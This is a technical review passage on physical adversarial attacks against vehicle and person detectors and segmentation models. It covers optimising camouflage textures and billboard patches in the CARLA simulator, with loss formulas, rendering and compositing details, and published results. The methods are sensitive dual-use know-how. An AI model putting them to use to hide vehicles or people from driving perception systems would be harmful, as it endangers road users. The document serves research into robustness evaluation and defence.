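where F̄ is the mean loss. For texture A and γ = 1, the front and side each have a weight of 0.08 and the rear has 0.83. For γ = 10, the weights are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38. A very large γ gives the ordinary average, and a γ close to zero gives the worst case.

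Wang and colleagues report average improvements of 9 to 35 percent over a standard attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. These were flat images, so it is unknown how large the gain would be for a texture on a car.

The shape of the loss can have a similar effect. Suryanto and colleagues use −log(1 − s), where s is the detector's score. This loss rises steeply as s approaches 1, so a view in which the detector is still confident contributes a large gradient. The average loss is then 0.57 for texture A and 0.51 for texture B, so even plain averaging favours B.

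### Ways of storing the texture

The attacker also has to decide which numbers to optimise. If these are colours attached to the faces of the mesh, as in the 2017 renderer, the mesh limits the resolution, and the colours don't fit another car because its mesh has different faces.

With a full UV map, the attacker chooses the resolution, and each spot on the car can have its own colour. Li and colleagues used a map of 480 × 480 texels, or about 690,000 colour values, which they could print, cut out and stick on the matching parts of a model car. But the map fits only one vehicle model, and they describe such textures as slow to render and hard to optimise. Each texel gets gradients only from views that show the one spot it colours.

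A small tile that repeats over the whole car avoids these problems. Almost every view shows every texel of the tile, so each texel regularly receives a gradient, and the same tile fits any vehicle. Every panel then carries the same pattern, as with the repeated block in the 2020 search attack. DTA, an earlier attack by Suryanto's group (2022), placed its tile on the car with a simple projection that was inaccurate on curved panels.

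*ACTIVE* replaces that projection with triplanar mapping, which projects the tile from three directions at right angles to one another. For each pixel on the car, the program computes the position (x, y, z) of the surface point and the direction n that the surface faces, using the depth image and the camera parameters. It then picks the axis along which n is longest and uses the other two coordinates to look up the tile:

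- if |nₓ| is largest, use (y, z) mod s
- if |n_y| is largest, use (x, z) mod s
- if |n_z| is largest, use (x, y) mod s

Here s is the width of the tile, and "mod s" means the remainder after dividing by s, which makes the tile repeat. Suppose a point on the door is at (1.30, 0.90, 0.75) in metres, the door faces mostly along the y axis, and the tile is 0.5 metres wide. The program looks up the tile at (0.30, 0.25), which is just over halfway across and halfway up.

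A tilted surface stretches the pattern by a factor of 1 divided by the length of n along the chosen axis. The largest of the three components is at least 1/√3, so triplanar mapping never stretches the pattern by more than √3, or about 1.73, while a projection from one direction has no such limit. But the pattern breaks where the surface curves from one projection into another, such as at the rounded edge of the bonnet. Li and colleagues also object that the method paints onto a flat image instead of the 3D model, which makes the pattern's shape inaccurate on curved surfaces.

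| Storage | Resolution | Views that train a texel | Use on other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours per face | Fixed by the mesh | Those that show the face | No |
| Full UV map | Free choice | Those that show the spot | No |
| Tile, simple projection | One small tile | Almost all | Yes, distorted on curves |
| Tile, triplanar mapping | One small tile | Almost all | Yes, with limited stretching |

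Li and colleagues instead used a neural network to generate the UV map, and optimised the network's weights rather than the texels. With a texture over the whole body, this lowered YOLOv5's average precision to 8.8 percent, compared with 49.3 percent when they optimised the texels directly. One likely reason is that each weight affects many texels, so a gradient from one view also changes parts of the car that the view doesn't show. Average precision was higher, at 41.5 percent, when the network's texture covered only parts such as the doors and roof.

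### ACTIVE's results in simulation

Suryanto and colleagues optimised a tile of 64 × 64 texels on five car models at once, using 15,000 CARLA images and YOLOv3 as the white-box detector. A learned renderer recoloured the car in each image while keeping its light and reflections. The loss penalised the highest score for any class among the predicted boxes that overlapped the true box by more than half. This was meant to make the detector find no object, rather than mistake the car for something else.

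They then put the tile on an Audi e-tron in CARLA and photographed it from varied positions:

| Detector | Unpainted | Random pattern | *ACTIVE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 90.67 | 70.01 | 19.52 |
| SSD | 92.20 | 79.01 | 33.56 |
| Faster R-CNN | 87.84 | 74.41 | 41.70 |
| Mask R-CNN | 94.30 | 69.09 | 45.08 |

The random pattern lowered YOLOv3's score by 21 points without any optimisation, so these detectors have some trouble with any strangely painted car. The optimised tile lowered the score by another 50 points.

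The tile also worked on five car models not used in the optimisation. On these cars, YOLOv3's score fell from 85.98 to 22.55, and the newer YOLOv7's fell from 92.54 to 41.55. The Pyramid Vision Transformer, a detector with a different type of network, still scored 51.54. On a truck and a bus, the tile beat the other textures the group tested.

The group also tested the method with and without triplanar mapping, which is a way of storing the texture, and random changes to the size, position, brightness and contrast of the finished images. With neither, YOLOv3 scored 60.13. Triplanar mapping alone lowered the score to 43.70, the random changes alone lowered it to 38.85, and the two together lowered it to 22.48.

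Other groups' tests don't settle whether a tile is better than a texture made for one car. On YOLOv3, Suryanto and colleagues measured 76.92 for *FCA*, which colours one particular car, and 19.52 for their own tile, *ACTIVE*. Li and colleagues found the opposite order on the same detector, with 26.5 for *FCA* and 49.7 for *ACTIVE*. However, they drew *FCA* with its original renderer and applied *ACTIVE*'s tile by repeated projection, apparently without triplanar mapping. Liang and colleagues converted both to UV maps, tested them in CARLA and got 52.56 for *FCA* and 32.18 for *ACTIVE*. How researchers transfer a texture to the test can therefore change which attack looks stronger.

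### Penalties for smooth, printable and inconspicuous textures

Without further constraints, the optimiser often produces garish noise that a printer can't reproduce and a camera can't resolve. Attackers therefore add penalties to the loss. The smoothness penalty, or total variation, grows with the difference between neighbouring texels. Li and colleagues use

L_smooth = (1/N) Σ [ (Tᵢ,ⱼ − Tᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (Tᵢ,ⱼ − Tᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² ]

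where N is the number of texels in the painted area. Neighbours with brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.8 add 0.36 to the sum, and neighbours with 0.5 and 0.6 add 0.01.

The non-printability score compares each texel with a set of colours p that the printer can produce:

L_print = Σ minₚ ‖Tᵢ,ⱼ − p‖

If the nearest printable colour to pure red (1, 0, 0) is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a pure red texel adds 0.24 to the penalty. Hull and colleagues' version multiplies the texel's distances to all the printable colours, so it is also zero when the texel's colour is printable. Athalye and colleagues instead handled printing errors within EOT, by randomly changing each colour channel during optimisation. This suits a printer whose errors vary from print to print, because no fixed list of colours can describe them.

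A third kind of penalty makes the car resemble its surroundings. Suryanto and colleagues extract the dominant colours of the background images and penalise each texel's distance from the nearest one. Li and colleagues take the average background colour c and an allowed variation u, and penalise

(T − (c − u))² + (T − (c + u))² = 2(T − c)² + 2u²

On the right-hand side, u adds only a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The formula as published pulls every texel towards the average colour, even when the texel is already within the allowed range.

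Making the texture resemble the background weakened the attack in both groups' tests. In Li and colleagues' tests on YOLOv5, the penalty lowered the attack success rate from 91.08 to 83.56 percent in desert scenes, from 92.59 to 87.27 percent on grass, and from 87.86 to 84.89 percent on highways. They counted every image without a confident detection as a success, but this hardly affects the comparison because the detector missed the unpainted car in less than 1 percent of images. In the full version of *ACTIVE*, the background penalty raised YOLOv3's average precision from 22.48 to 24.34, meaning the attack was slightly weaker.

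The smoothness penalty had no such drawback in *ACTIVE*. Adding it alone lowered the score to 20.21, and Suryanto and colleagues point out that cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring texels. Adding both penalties raised the score to 28.22. Differences of about two points may be due to chance, but the increase of almost six points is less likely to be.

Li and colleagues report more puzzling results. On YOLOv5, the attack without penalties left an average precision of 22.6 percent. Adding only the smoothness penalty raised it to 53.4, and adding only the printability penalty raised it to 28.1, but adding both lowered it to 8.8. The same pattern appeared on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They do not explain why the penalties weaken the attack separately but strengthen it together, and they report only one score per detector for each combination. Repeated runs with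 different random starting textures would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

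## How is a texture trained on a rendered car placed in a CARLA scene?

CARLA returns no gradients and the neural renderer draws only the car, so the attacker combines their images. The attacker records an image of a car in CARLA, uses the neural renderer to draw the same car from the same angle with the current texture, and pastes the drawing over the original car. The attacker then runs the detector on the combined image and backpropagates from its output through the pasted car to the texels.

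### From a CARLA image to a texel

The first step is to place a car and a camera in the simulated town and record an image, along with the data needed to redraw the car later. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), the extended version of *RAUCA*, describes a dataset that contains the image, the true labels, the camera's position and angle, the car's location, and a mask that marks the car's pixels.

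The second step converts the camera. CARLA gives positions in the coordinates of the town, while the neural renderer needs to know where the camera is relative to the car. If c is the camera's position, v the car's position and ψ the car's heading, the camera's position as seen from the car is

p = R(−ψ) (c − v)

where R(−ψ) turns the scene back by the car's heading. Suppose the car is at (100, 50, 0) and faces along the y axis, so its heading is 90 degrees, and the camera is at (100, 40, 5). The difference is (0, −10, 5), and turning it back by 90 degrees gives (−10, 0, 5). The camera is 10 units behind the car and 5 units above it, so it looks down at about 27 degrees. The two programs must also agree on the field of view, the size of the car and the direction of each axis. A wrong sign on one axis produces a mirror image of the car.

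The neural renderer then draws the car alone, which gives an image O. To combine it with the CARLA image I, the program uses the mask m, which is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere:

I_adv = m · O + (1 − m) · I

The mask also keeps objects in front of the car visible. If a lamp post hides part of the door, the mask is 0 on the post, so the rendered car doesn't cover it.

Finally, the detector processes I_adv, and backpropagation returns an error signal δ for each pixel. Compositing adds one multiplication to the chain rule. With the matrix A from the earlier texture formula, the gradient is

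∂L/∂T = Aᵀ (m δ)

Error signals pass back to the texels in full from door pixels, where the mask is 1, and not at all from road pixels, where it is 0. The street still influences the texture, because the detector processes the whole image and the error signals on the door depend on what surrounds it. The mask doesn't depend on the texels, so this gradient is still exact.

The extended *RAUCA* paper writes the same operation as an addition, setting the car's pixels in the CARLA image to zero and then adding the rendered car. The two formulas give the same picture when the mask and the rendered car have exactly the same outline. If the rendered car extends past the mask, addition makes the pixels where it overlaps the street too bright, while the masked formula cuts off the part outside the mask.

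### DAS: distracting the model's attention

The attack in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, known as DAS, paints only some of the car's panels and starts from an ordinary picture, such as a sticker of a smiling face. It converts the picture into a texture and adds it to the car's existing one. The optimiser then changes this texture, but pays a penalty for moving away from it:

L_e = ‖(βE + 1) · (T − T₀)‖²

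Here T₀ is the starting texture, E is 1 on the edges of the picture and 0 elsewhere, and β is 8. The penalty for changing a texel on an edge is therefore 81 times the penalty for changing any other texel by the same amount. This is meant to keep the smile recognisable, so that a passer-by sees a decorated car.

The adversarial part of the loss works on an attention map, which estimates how much each region of the image contributes to the model's score for "car". DAS looks for connected regions where the map exceeds a threshold and minimises

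L_d = (1/K) Σ Gₖ / (N − Nₖ)

where K is the number of regions, Gₖ the sum of the map's values in region k, Nₖ the region's size and N the size of the whole map. For example, a map of 100 cells might have one region of 20 cells whose values add up to 16. The loss is 16 / 80 = 0.20. If the region breaks into two of 10 cells, each with a sum of 8, the loss falls to 0.089, although the total attention is the same. The loss thus rewards both weaker and more scattered attention. The reasoning behind it is that different models attend to similar parts of an object, so a texture that scatters one model's attention should also affect others.

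To build the dataset, the DAS researchers placed the car at 155 random points in CARLA and took 100 images at each. They set the camera at a distance of 5, 10, 15 or 20, a downward angle of 22.5, 45, 67.5 or 90 degrees, and one of eight compass directions. They used 12,500 images for training and 3,000 for testing, and later attacks, including *FCA*, reused this dataset. At 100 images per point, the split matches 125 training points and 30 test points, so the test locations may well have been new, but the camera distances, angles and directions came from the same few options.

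None of those viewpoints is close to street level. Every car more than 14.5 metres from the roadside camera described earlier appears at a flatter angle than any in the set, and the set includes no view from a dashboard camera.

The optimisation ran for at most five epochs (passes through the training images) with the Adam optimiser and a step size of 0.01. The attention maps came from the classifier ResNet-50 or the detector YOLOv4, and all the tests used other models. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 73.51 to 32.49 percent and DenseNet's from 71.91 to 55.42 percent. Detectors were harder to fool. YOLOv5's P@0.5, the percentage of correct detections, fell from 92.07 to 72.58.

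An ablation tested the attention loss and the naturalness penalty, which preserves the smile, separately and together. Averaged over four classifiers, accuracy was 65.1 percent on the plain car, 58.2 percent with the naturalness penalty alone, 36.3 percent with the attention loss alone and 39.5 percent with both. Preserving the smile therefore weakened the attack by about three points. With the naturalness penalty alone, VGG-19's accuracy rose from 40.62 to 50.00 percent, so an unusual texture can also help a classifier that was doing badly.

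### FCA: covering the whole car

*FCA* (Full-coverage Camouflage Attack) omits the smile and covers the car's whole body with the pattern, so some of the pattern stays visible even when another object hides half the car.

The white-box model is YOLOv3, and the loss acts directly on the detector's output. It has three adversarial terms, each with its own weight:

- The objectness term lowers the detector's confidence that a box contains any object.
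- The IoU term reduces the overlap between the detected box and the car's true box.
- The class term lowers the score for "car".

The last term in the loss is a smoothness penalty. The optimisation again uses Adam and runs for five epochs, or 62,500 rendered views on the DAS training set.

The terms attack different parts of a detection, and *FCA*'s project page shows the result of using them one at a time, together with the smoothness term. The objectness term makes the detector miss the car, the IoU term suppresses the box around it, and the class term makes the detector label it as something else. All three outcomes can lower P@0.5, but they aren't equally dangerous on a road. A driving system that labels a car as a kite has still detected an obstacle. A box whose overlap falls from 0.67 to 0.43 counts as a miss, even though the detector has found the car and labelled it correctly. P@0.5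 doesn't distinguish these cases from a car that isn't detected at all.

*FCA*'s texture had a far larger effect than earlier attacks on detectors it wasn't optimised against. The values are P@0.5 in percent:

| Texture | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 92.07 | 86.04 |
| MeshAdv | 72.45 | 71.84 |
| CAMOU | 74.01 | 69.64 |
| DAS | 72.58 | 62.11 |
| *FCA* | 32.07 | 34.00 |

*FCA* removed 65 percent of YOLOv5's correct detections and 60 percent of Faster R-CNN's, where DAS had removed 21 and 28 percent. The scores for the plain car and the three older attacks also stand in the DAS paper, whose researchers had reimplemented MeshAdv and CAMOU themselves. (*FCA* also lists DAS's score on a third detector, SSD, as 68.81, but the original value is 65.81.)

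The gap between *FCA* and DAS is too large to be due to chance, but the methods differ in more than coverage. DAS had to preserve a smiling face, and it optimised attention maps from YOLOv4 instead of the output of YOLOv3. A fair test of coverage would run *FCA*'s loss on the panels that DAS painted, but the comparison doesn't include this test.

There is less evidence on distance and occlusion. The project page shows attacks from camera distances of 3, 5 and 10 and from elevations of 0 to 50 degrees, including ground level, which the DAS dataset lacks. It also shows examples with the car partly hidden, and textures initialised from the car's basic colours, random noise and zeros. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack works at each distance or when a quarter of the car is hidden.

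### What the pasted car lacks

A composited image can differ from what the simulator would have drawn, even if it looks convincing at a glance. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA*, attribute the differences to rendering the car and its surroundings separately. They point to shadows, reflected light and the windscreen, which should be transparent.

Pasting the rendered car into the CARLA image preserves only some of the shadows. If CARLA rendered the scene with the original car in it, the car's shadow is still on the road, and it still fits because repainting a car doesn't change its shape. If CARLA rendered an empty street, the pasted car has no shadow and seems to float. In either case, the shadow of a tree across the bonnet is lost, because the new pixels replace the old ones and the neural renderer doesn't model the tree. On a wet road, the reflection under the car would keep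 the colour of the old paint.

The lighting on the paint matters most because the attack consists entirely of paint. Suppose the neural renderer multiplies each texel by 0.75. Two neighbouring texels with values of 0.2 and 0.8 then become pixels of 0.15 and 0.60, a difference of 0.45. In the simulator, under a cloudy sky, the lighting on the same panel might multiply the texels by 0.2 and add 0.3 from the sky's reflection. The pixels would then be 0.34 and 0.46, a difference of 0.12, so the detector would receive about a quarter of the contrast present during optimisation. The added reflection doesn't depend on the texel, so the attacker can't remove it by changing the paint.

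Weather causes the same problem, because rain, fog and dusk change every pixel in the CARLA image except those of the pasted car. Later attacks such as *RAUCA* add a trained network that applies the scene's lighting and weather effects to the car.

Masks cause smaller errors of their own. If the renderer draws a car that is 100 pixels wide and 50 high two pixels too far to the right, a strip with an area of about 100 pixels opens on the left. With the masked formula, the strip shows the renderer's empty background, which is often black. The strip is only 2 percent of the car's area, but it might affect a detector because it lies along the outline. The strip appears in every such image, so the optimiser may settle on a pattern that works only in combination with it.

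### Composited scores and simulator scores

These flaws affect training, and also testing if the test images come from the same pipeline. A score on composited images measures how the detector responds to the kind of image the texture was optimised for. To test the simulated car itself, the researcher has to load the finished texture into CARLA, render the car with the simulator's own lights and materials, and run the detector on the result. This step needs no gradient, so the only obstacle is the work of transferring the texture.

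The detection scores given above for DAS and *FCA* were measured on composited images. *DTA* and *ACTIVE*, both by Suryanto and colleagues, report scores measured in the simulator. The team changed CARLA's code so that it could repaint its cars, and used an Unreal Engine setting that repeats a pattern across the surface without the car's own UV map.

A texture's results on composited images can differ greatly from its results in the simulator. When *FCA*'s published texture was retested for *ACTIVE*, YOLOv3's average precision was 52.05 percent on composited images and 92.28 percent on simulator images. For DAS, the two scores were 88.55 and 96.09. Suryanto and colleagues report that reflected light covered most of both textures. The plain car scored 99.57 in the simulator but has no score on composited images, so we can't tell how much of the drop to 52.05 came from the pattern and how much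 from pasting a car into the picture.

### A benchmark with matched lights

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, tried to make the two renderers' images match more closely without replacing either renderer. Earlier pipelines passed only positions from CARLA to the neural renderer, so the car had the same lighting at noon and at night. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023), identifies this as the cause of a significant discrepancy between the images.

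Jiang and colleagues therefore also give the neural renderer the colours and strengths of CARLA's lights and the direction of the directional light. These are exactly the inputs of the renderer's fixed shading formula. The paper describes the renderer as a trained network, but nothing in it is trained. A car at sunset can now look darker and redder, but it still has no reflections or shadows. The study doesn't compare results with and without the matched lights, or with images drawn entirely by CARLA, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

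With this pipeline they built a dataset called DCI. One part covers more than 20,000 locations with 40 angles and 15 distances. The other follows seven traffic scenes, such as leaving a car park or turning at a junction, at clear noon, on a clear night and at a wet, cloudy sunset. The car is an Audi e-tron with 23,145 triangles. They optimised three textures on the first part: DAS, *FCA*, and ASA, another attack based on attention. These are the average precisions there, in percent:

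| Texture | YOLOv3 | YOLOv6 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 65.37 | 73.39 | 56.81 |
| DAS | 57.39 | 65.66 | 50.49 |
| *FCA* | 56.80 | 68.44 | 47.21 |
| ASA | 41.59 | 65.68 | 44.76 |

(The published table gives *FCA*'s score on YOLOv3 as 456.8, and the text has the correct 56.8.)

ASA lowered the scores by 14.5 points on average, about twice as much as either of the others. YOLOv6 lost the least, at 6.8 points, compared with 9.3 for Faster R-CNN and 13.4 for YOLOv3. YOLOv3 may have been weaker partly because *FCA*'s original method used it as the white-box model.

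*FCA* lowered YOLOv5's score by 60 points in its own test, but lowered no detector's score by more than 10 points in Jiang and colleagues' study. The study used more varied views and a different measure, but the training probably matters too. Jiang and colleagues optimised each texture for one epoch, one image at a time, with a step size of 0.00001. If each step moved a texel by that amount, 20,000 steps could change its colour by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original DAS attack used a step size 1,000 times as large. Jiang and colleagues suggest that attacks may be approaching a common limit, because the precision-recall curves for different textures looked alike in several scenes. The curves would also look alike if the textures had barely changed from their starting colours.

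The results for individual scenes need even more caution. The drops listed for the traffic circle are the same as the averages for the first part of the dataset. In the Stationary B scene, YOLOv6 is listed as gaining 7 points under attack from a starting score of 100 percent, which is impossible. The rows have probably shifted by one scene. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that detectors do better in static scenes, but only one of the two stationary scenes supports this. In the other, all three detectors scored lower than in both straight-driving scenes.

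### The same method on a person

The same pipeline can be used on objects other than cars. In *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) used the same renderer and compositing formula on a 3D model of a person with 1,840 faces, in Unreal Engine scenes of a winter valley, a forest and a desert. They first optimised the texture to match the background, so that people would overlook the figure, and then optimised it against YOLOv3 while penalising departures from the matching colours. YOLOv3's P@0.5 fell from 100 percent to 25.4 percent in the valley, 23.8 percent in the forest and 10.0 percent in the desert. Matching the background had already lowered it to 72.6, 68.8 and 29.8 percent, which accounts for most of the drop in the desert.

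These scores also come from composited images, and the compositing was looser than for the cars. Sun and colleagues made 5,000 training pictures by pairing each of 500 renderings of the person with each of 10 background images, whether or not the camera angles matched.

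## How are flat adversarial patches optimised and placed in a simulator?

A flat patch on a billboard or road is a rectangle, so the positions of its four corners in the image determine where every other point on it appears. A short formula with an exact gradient can therefore place the patch in the image, whereas a painted car needs a mesh renderer. The formula does not account for the simulator's lighting, which researchers have handled in several ways.

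### Four corners and a formula

A homography is the mapping from a flat surface to its picture in a camera. If (u, v) is a point on the patch and (x, y) the pixel where it appears, then

x = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉)

y = (h₄u + h₅v + h₆) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉)

Multiplying all nine coefficients by the same nonzero number doesn't change the mapping, so only eight are free. Each corner gives two equations, one for x and one for y, so four corners give the eight equations needed to find them.

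Suppose a billboard 7.5 metres wide stands at an angle beside the road. Its near edge is 8 metres ahead of the camera and 2 metres to the right, and its far edge is 12.5 metres ahead and 8 metres to the right. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point u metres from the near edge appears at

x = 1,000 (2 + 0.8u) / (8 + 0.6u)

pixels to the right of the image's centre. The edges land at 250 and 640, and the middle of the board lands at 488. The near half of the patch is therefore 238 pixels wide and the far half only 152, which simple stretching would get wrong.

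To draw the patch, the program takes each pixel between the corners, inverts the formula to find the matching point on the patch, and blends the texels nearest that point. The image is the same weighted sum as for a car texture, I = A T + B, so its gradient with respect to T is exact.

In CARLA, the attacker can calculate where the board's corners fall in the image, because the simulator provides the positions of both the board and the camera. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) placed their patches this way in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* and list the steps in the supplementary material. They converted each corner from the board's coordinates to the town's, then to the camera's, and projected it onto the image. They then used the Kornia library to compute the mapping from the four corners and warp the patch.

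If a lamp post stands in front of the board, the program also needs a mask. If the surface is curved, like a car door, the four corners no longer determine where the points between them go.

### Filming a placeholder

One common method is to record images of a plain panel in the simulator, usually bright green, and replace it with the patch afterwards. The program finds the panel's corners in each image, warps the patch to fit them, and uses the simulator's data to ensure that cars and other objects in front of the panel still cover the patch. Once the images exist, the attacker can try any number of patches without running the simulator again.

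Phute and colleagues point out that the estimated corners may shift by a couple of pixels from frame to frame, which can change the patch's appearance drastically. If a patch 300 texels wide fills only 40 pixels in a distant view, an error of 2 pixels moves the pattern by 15 texels. A printed patch would not move on its board. Phute and colleagues expect the error to make attacks look stronger than they are, although it could also weaken an attack that depends on the pattern's alignment.

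The scene's lighting also has no effect on a pasted patch. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of adding a patch to a shaded pavement in CARLA. The first pastes the patch directly into the image, so it has no shadow on it. The second, DAPRICOT, measures how the scene has changed the green panel's colour and applies a similar correction to the patch, but visible flaws remain. The third loads the patch into CARLA as the panel's texture, and the engine gives it the same shadows, light and reflections as everything around it.

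Phute and colleagues describe pasting as current practice in 2026. For testing, at least, several groups had already moved to the third version.

### Billboards against segmentation

In early work, Nesti and colleagues attacked semantic segmentation models, which assign a class such as road, pavement or car to every pixel. They added three billboards to a CARLA town and collected 150 training images around each. They optimised a patch on composited images, then attached it to the billboard in the simulator as a decal, the engine's equivalent of a sticker, and recorded new test images.

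The attack's loss concentrates on pixels outside the patch that the model still labels correctly. It computes separate gradients for these pixels and for those already mislabelled, scales both to the same length, and adds them with weights γ and 1 − γ respectively. In one version, γ is the share of pixels still labelled correctly. If that share is 75 percent, the gradient for the correctly labelled pixels gets three times the weight of the other, and this weight shrinks as the attack succeeds. On street photographs, the attack with this loss levelled off after about 25 passes through the data, while the attack with the ordinary loss was still improving slowly after 200.

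They compared four patches on each billboard. One was random. One was optimised at a fixed position in the centre of the image. The EOT patch was optimised with random shifts and changes of size, and the scene-specific patch with the correct homography for each image. The scores are mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes, so lower values mean a stronger attack:

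| Model and scene | Random | Fixed position | EOT | Scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet, 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| ICNet, 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ICNet, 3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| BiSeNet, 1 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiSeNet, 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| BiSeNet, 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| DDRNet, 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| DDRNet, 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
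| DDRNet, 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The patches optimised at a fixed position had almost no effect in the simulator, although the same kind of patch was the strongest in a separate test that pasted patches into street photographs. In that test, the largest one lowered DDRNet's score to 0.09, compared with 0.65 for a random patch and 0.45 for an EOT patch. Success at a fixed position in pasted images is therefore very weak evidence of how a patch will perform on a real surface.

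Nesti and colleagues conclude that the scene-specific attack beat EOT in almost all cases, but to two decimal places it was better in four of the nine cases, equal in four and slightly worse in one. Correct geometry clearly helped in only two, BiSeNet in scene 1 and DDRNet in scene 2.

The number of texels also mattered, because too few leave the attacker little to adjust and too many make each texel smaller than an image pixel. The patch had 300 texels across 7.5 metres, so each was 2.5 centimetres wide. In images 2,048 pixels wide with CARLA's default 90-degree field of view, one texel fills one pixel at a distance of about 26 metres.

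Even the best patches did most of their damage close to the billboard and hardly transferred between models. In scene 1, the patch that lowered BiSeNet's score to 0.31 left both ICNet and DDRNet at 0.50, just below their scores with a random patch. A printed poster of 1 by 2 metres also altered ICNet's output only nearby, and its effect weakened as the camera moved away. In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022), Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues extended the attack to several patches in one image and again found that the effect often stayed close to the patch.

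### CARLA-GeAR

*CARLA-GeAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) turned the procedure into a tool for generating test images. The tool places the patch on a billboard or the back of a truck, and covers segmentation, 2D object detection, 3D object detection from a pair of cameras, and depth estimation from a single image.

According to the journal version of *CARLA-GeAR* (2024), the published data cover nine billboard locations and one truck. Each of these ten settings has 100 training images without a patch and several test sets of 50 images. The test sets share a random seed, so the cars, pedestrians and camera positions are identical and only the patch differs. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of any colourful poster in view.

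The group tested five weather settings at three billboards and found that weather had little effect on the attacks. They left out heavy rain, fog and night because the vision models had not been trained for them, so the result covers only mild changes. They also warn that an attack may not show up in the usual scores. In some scenes, mean average precision for object detection barely changed even though the patch visibly disturbed the detections.

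In their comparison of defences, three methods for detecting patches worked well in most scenes but poorly at two of the billboards and on the truck. Other researchers have since used the scenes to test their own defences. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), for example, includes tests at one of the double billboards.

### The simulator forward, a flat transform backward

CARLA-GeAR renders the finished patch realistically, but the optimiser still works on pasted images. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, brought the simulator's own images into the optimisation. At each step, CARLA renders the scene with the current patch and the detector processes that image. For the backward pass, a simple differentiable renderer stands in for CARLA. The combined image is

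g(δ) = r(x + δ) + sg[ c(p(x + δ), e) − r(x + δ) ]

where x is the original picture on the patch and δ the attacker's change to it. The function p prints the patch, c photographs it in its surroundings e, and r is the differentiable renderer. In the simulation, CARLA does the work of p and c. The stop-gradient operation sg returns its input unchanged in the forward pass but has a derivative of zero in the backward pass.

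In the forward pass, the two r terms cancel and leave the image from CARLA. In the backward pass, the bracket counts as a constant, so

∂L/∂δ ≈ ∂L/∂I · ∂r/∂δ

with the first factor computed on CARLA's image. This is a straight-through estimator of the usual kind. Its substitute gradient is the ordinary derivative of r and, unlike Kato et al.'s, doesn't depend on the loss.

In the cloudy scene described earlier, the light multiplied each texel by 0.2 and added 0.3, so a texel of 0.8 gives a pixel of 0.46 in CARLA. A flat renderer without lighting gives 0.8, so the estimator adds a constant of −0.34 to match CARLA. If the optimiser raises the texel by 0.1, the estimator predicts that the pixel will brighten by 0.1, but in CARLA it brightens by only 0.02. The predicted change has the right sign but is five times too large. The next rendering replaces the constant, so the error in the image doesn't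 build up.

Xu and colleagues argue that an estimated gradient only needs the right sign, because many attacks use only the sign. They reason that brightening a pixel before printing also brightens it in the photograph. This holds for one pixel at a time, but when a texel affects several pixels, its estimated gradient can have the wrong sign. Suppose a texel fills one pixel in the sun, where the light multiplies its value by 0.9, and one in the shade, where the factor is 0.2. If the error signals are +0.2 and −0.5, the true gradient is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.08. The estimator ignores the light and gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the texel moves the wrong way.

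The renderer r is only the perspective transform, implemented in PyTorch, which is sufficient for a rectangle. It must put the patch in exactly the same place as CARLA does, or the gradients reach the wrong texels. It also does not account for objects in front of the patch. Unless the program masks the pixels those objects cover, texels hidden behind a tree, for example, receive gradients even though changing them would not change the image.

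### Results with and without the estimator

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on paper, with the identity function in place of r. They printed six photographs, photographed the printouts with a phone, and attacked the classifier ResNet-50, which recognised five of the six unaltered pictures. Each optimisation step needed a new printout and photograph, and the experiment took 113 printouts. With changes of at most 4 on the 0 to 255 colour scale, three pictures were still correctly classified after an ordinary iterative attack and printing, compared with none when the attack used the estimator. Six pictures are a small sample, but the estimator also did better at every other size of change they tested.

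For the CARLA experiment, they recreated 20 scenes from a robustness evaluation by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each scene contains a rectangular screen for the patch. The target was a Faster R-CNN detector trained to find vehicles and pedestrians, and the patch was meant to disrupt detection across the scene, not to hide an object carrying it. They started from a picture of city art and limited how far each colour value could change. Average precision is at an IoU threshold of 0.5, in percent:

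| Patch | Average precision | False detections | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.81 | 10 | 303 |
| Unaltered city art | 43.29 | 15 | 306 |
| Changes up to 2 | 33.20 | 44 | 342 |
| Changes up to 4 | 17.12 | 86 | 391 |
| Changes up to 8 | 4.22 | 110 | 436 |
| No limit, without the estimator | 38.73 | 16 | 314 |
| No limit, with the estimator | 0.00 | 157 | 476 |

The last two rows are the most informative because both attacks used the same optimiser, step size and 500 steps. They probably also used the same perspective transform. If so, their gradients reached the patch through the same function, and the difference in results comes from the image the detector processed during optimisation. The patch optimised with a pasted image barely worked once CARLA had lit it. Optimising with the correct image produced a patch that defeated the detector completely, even though the gradient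 was rough.

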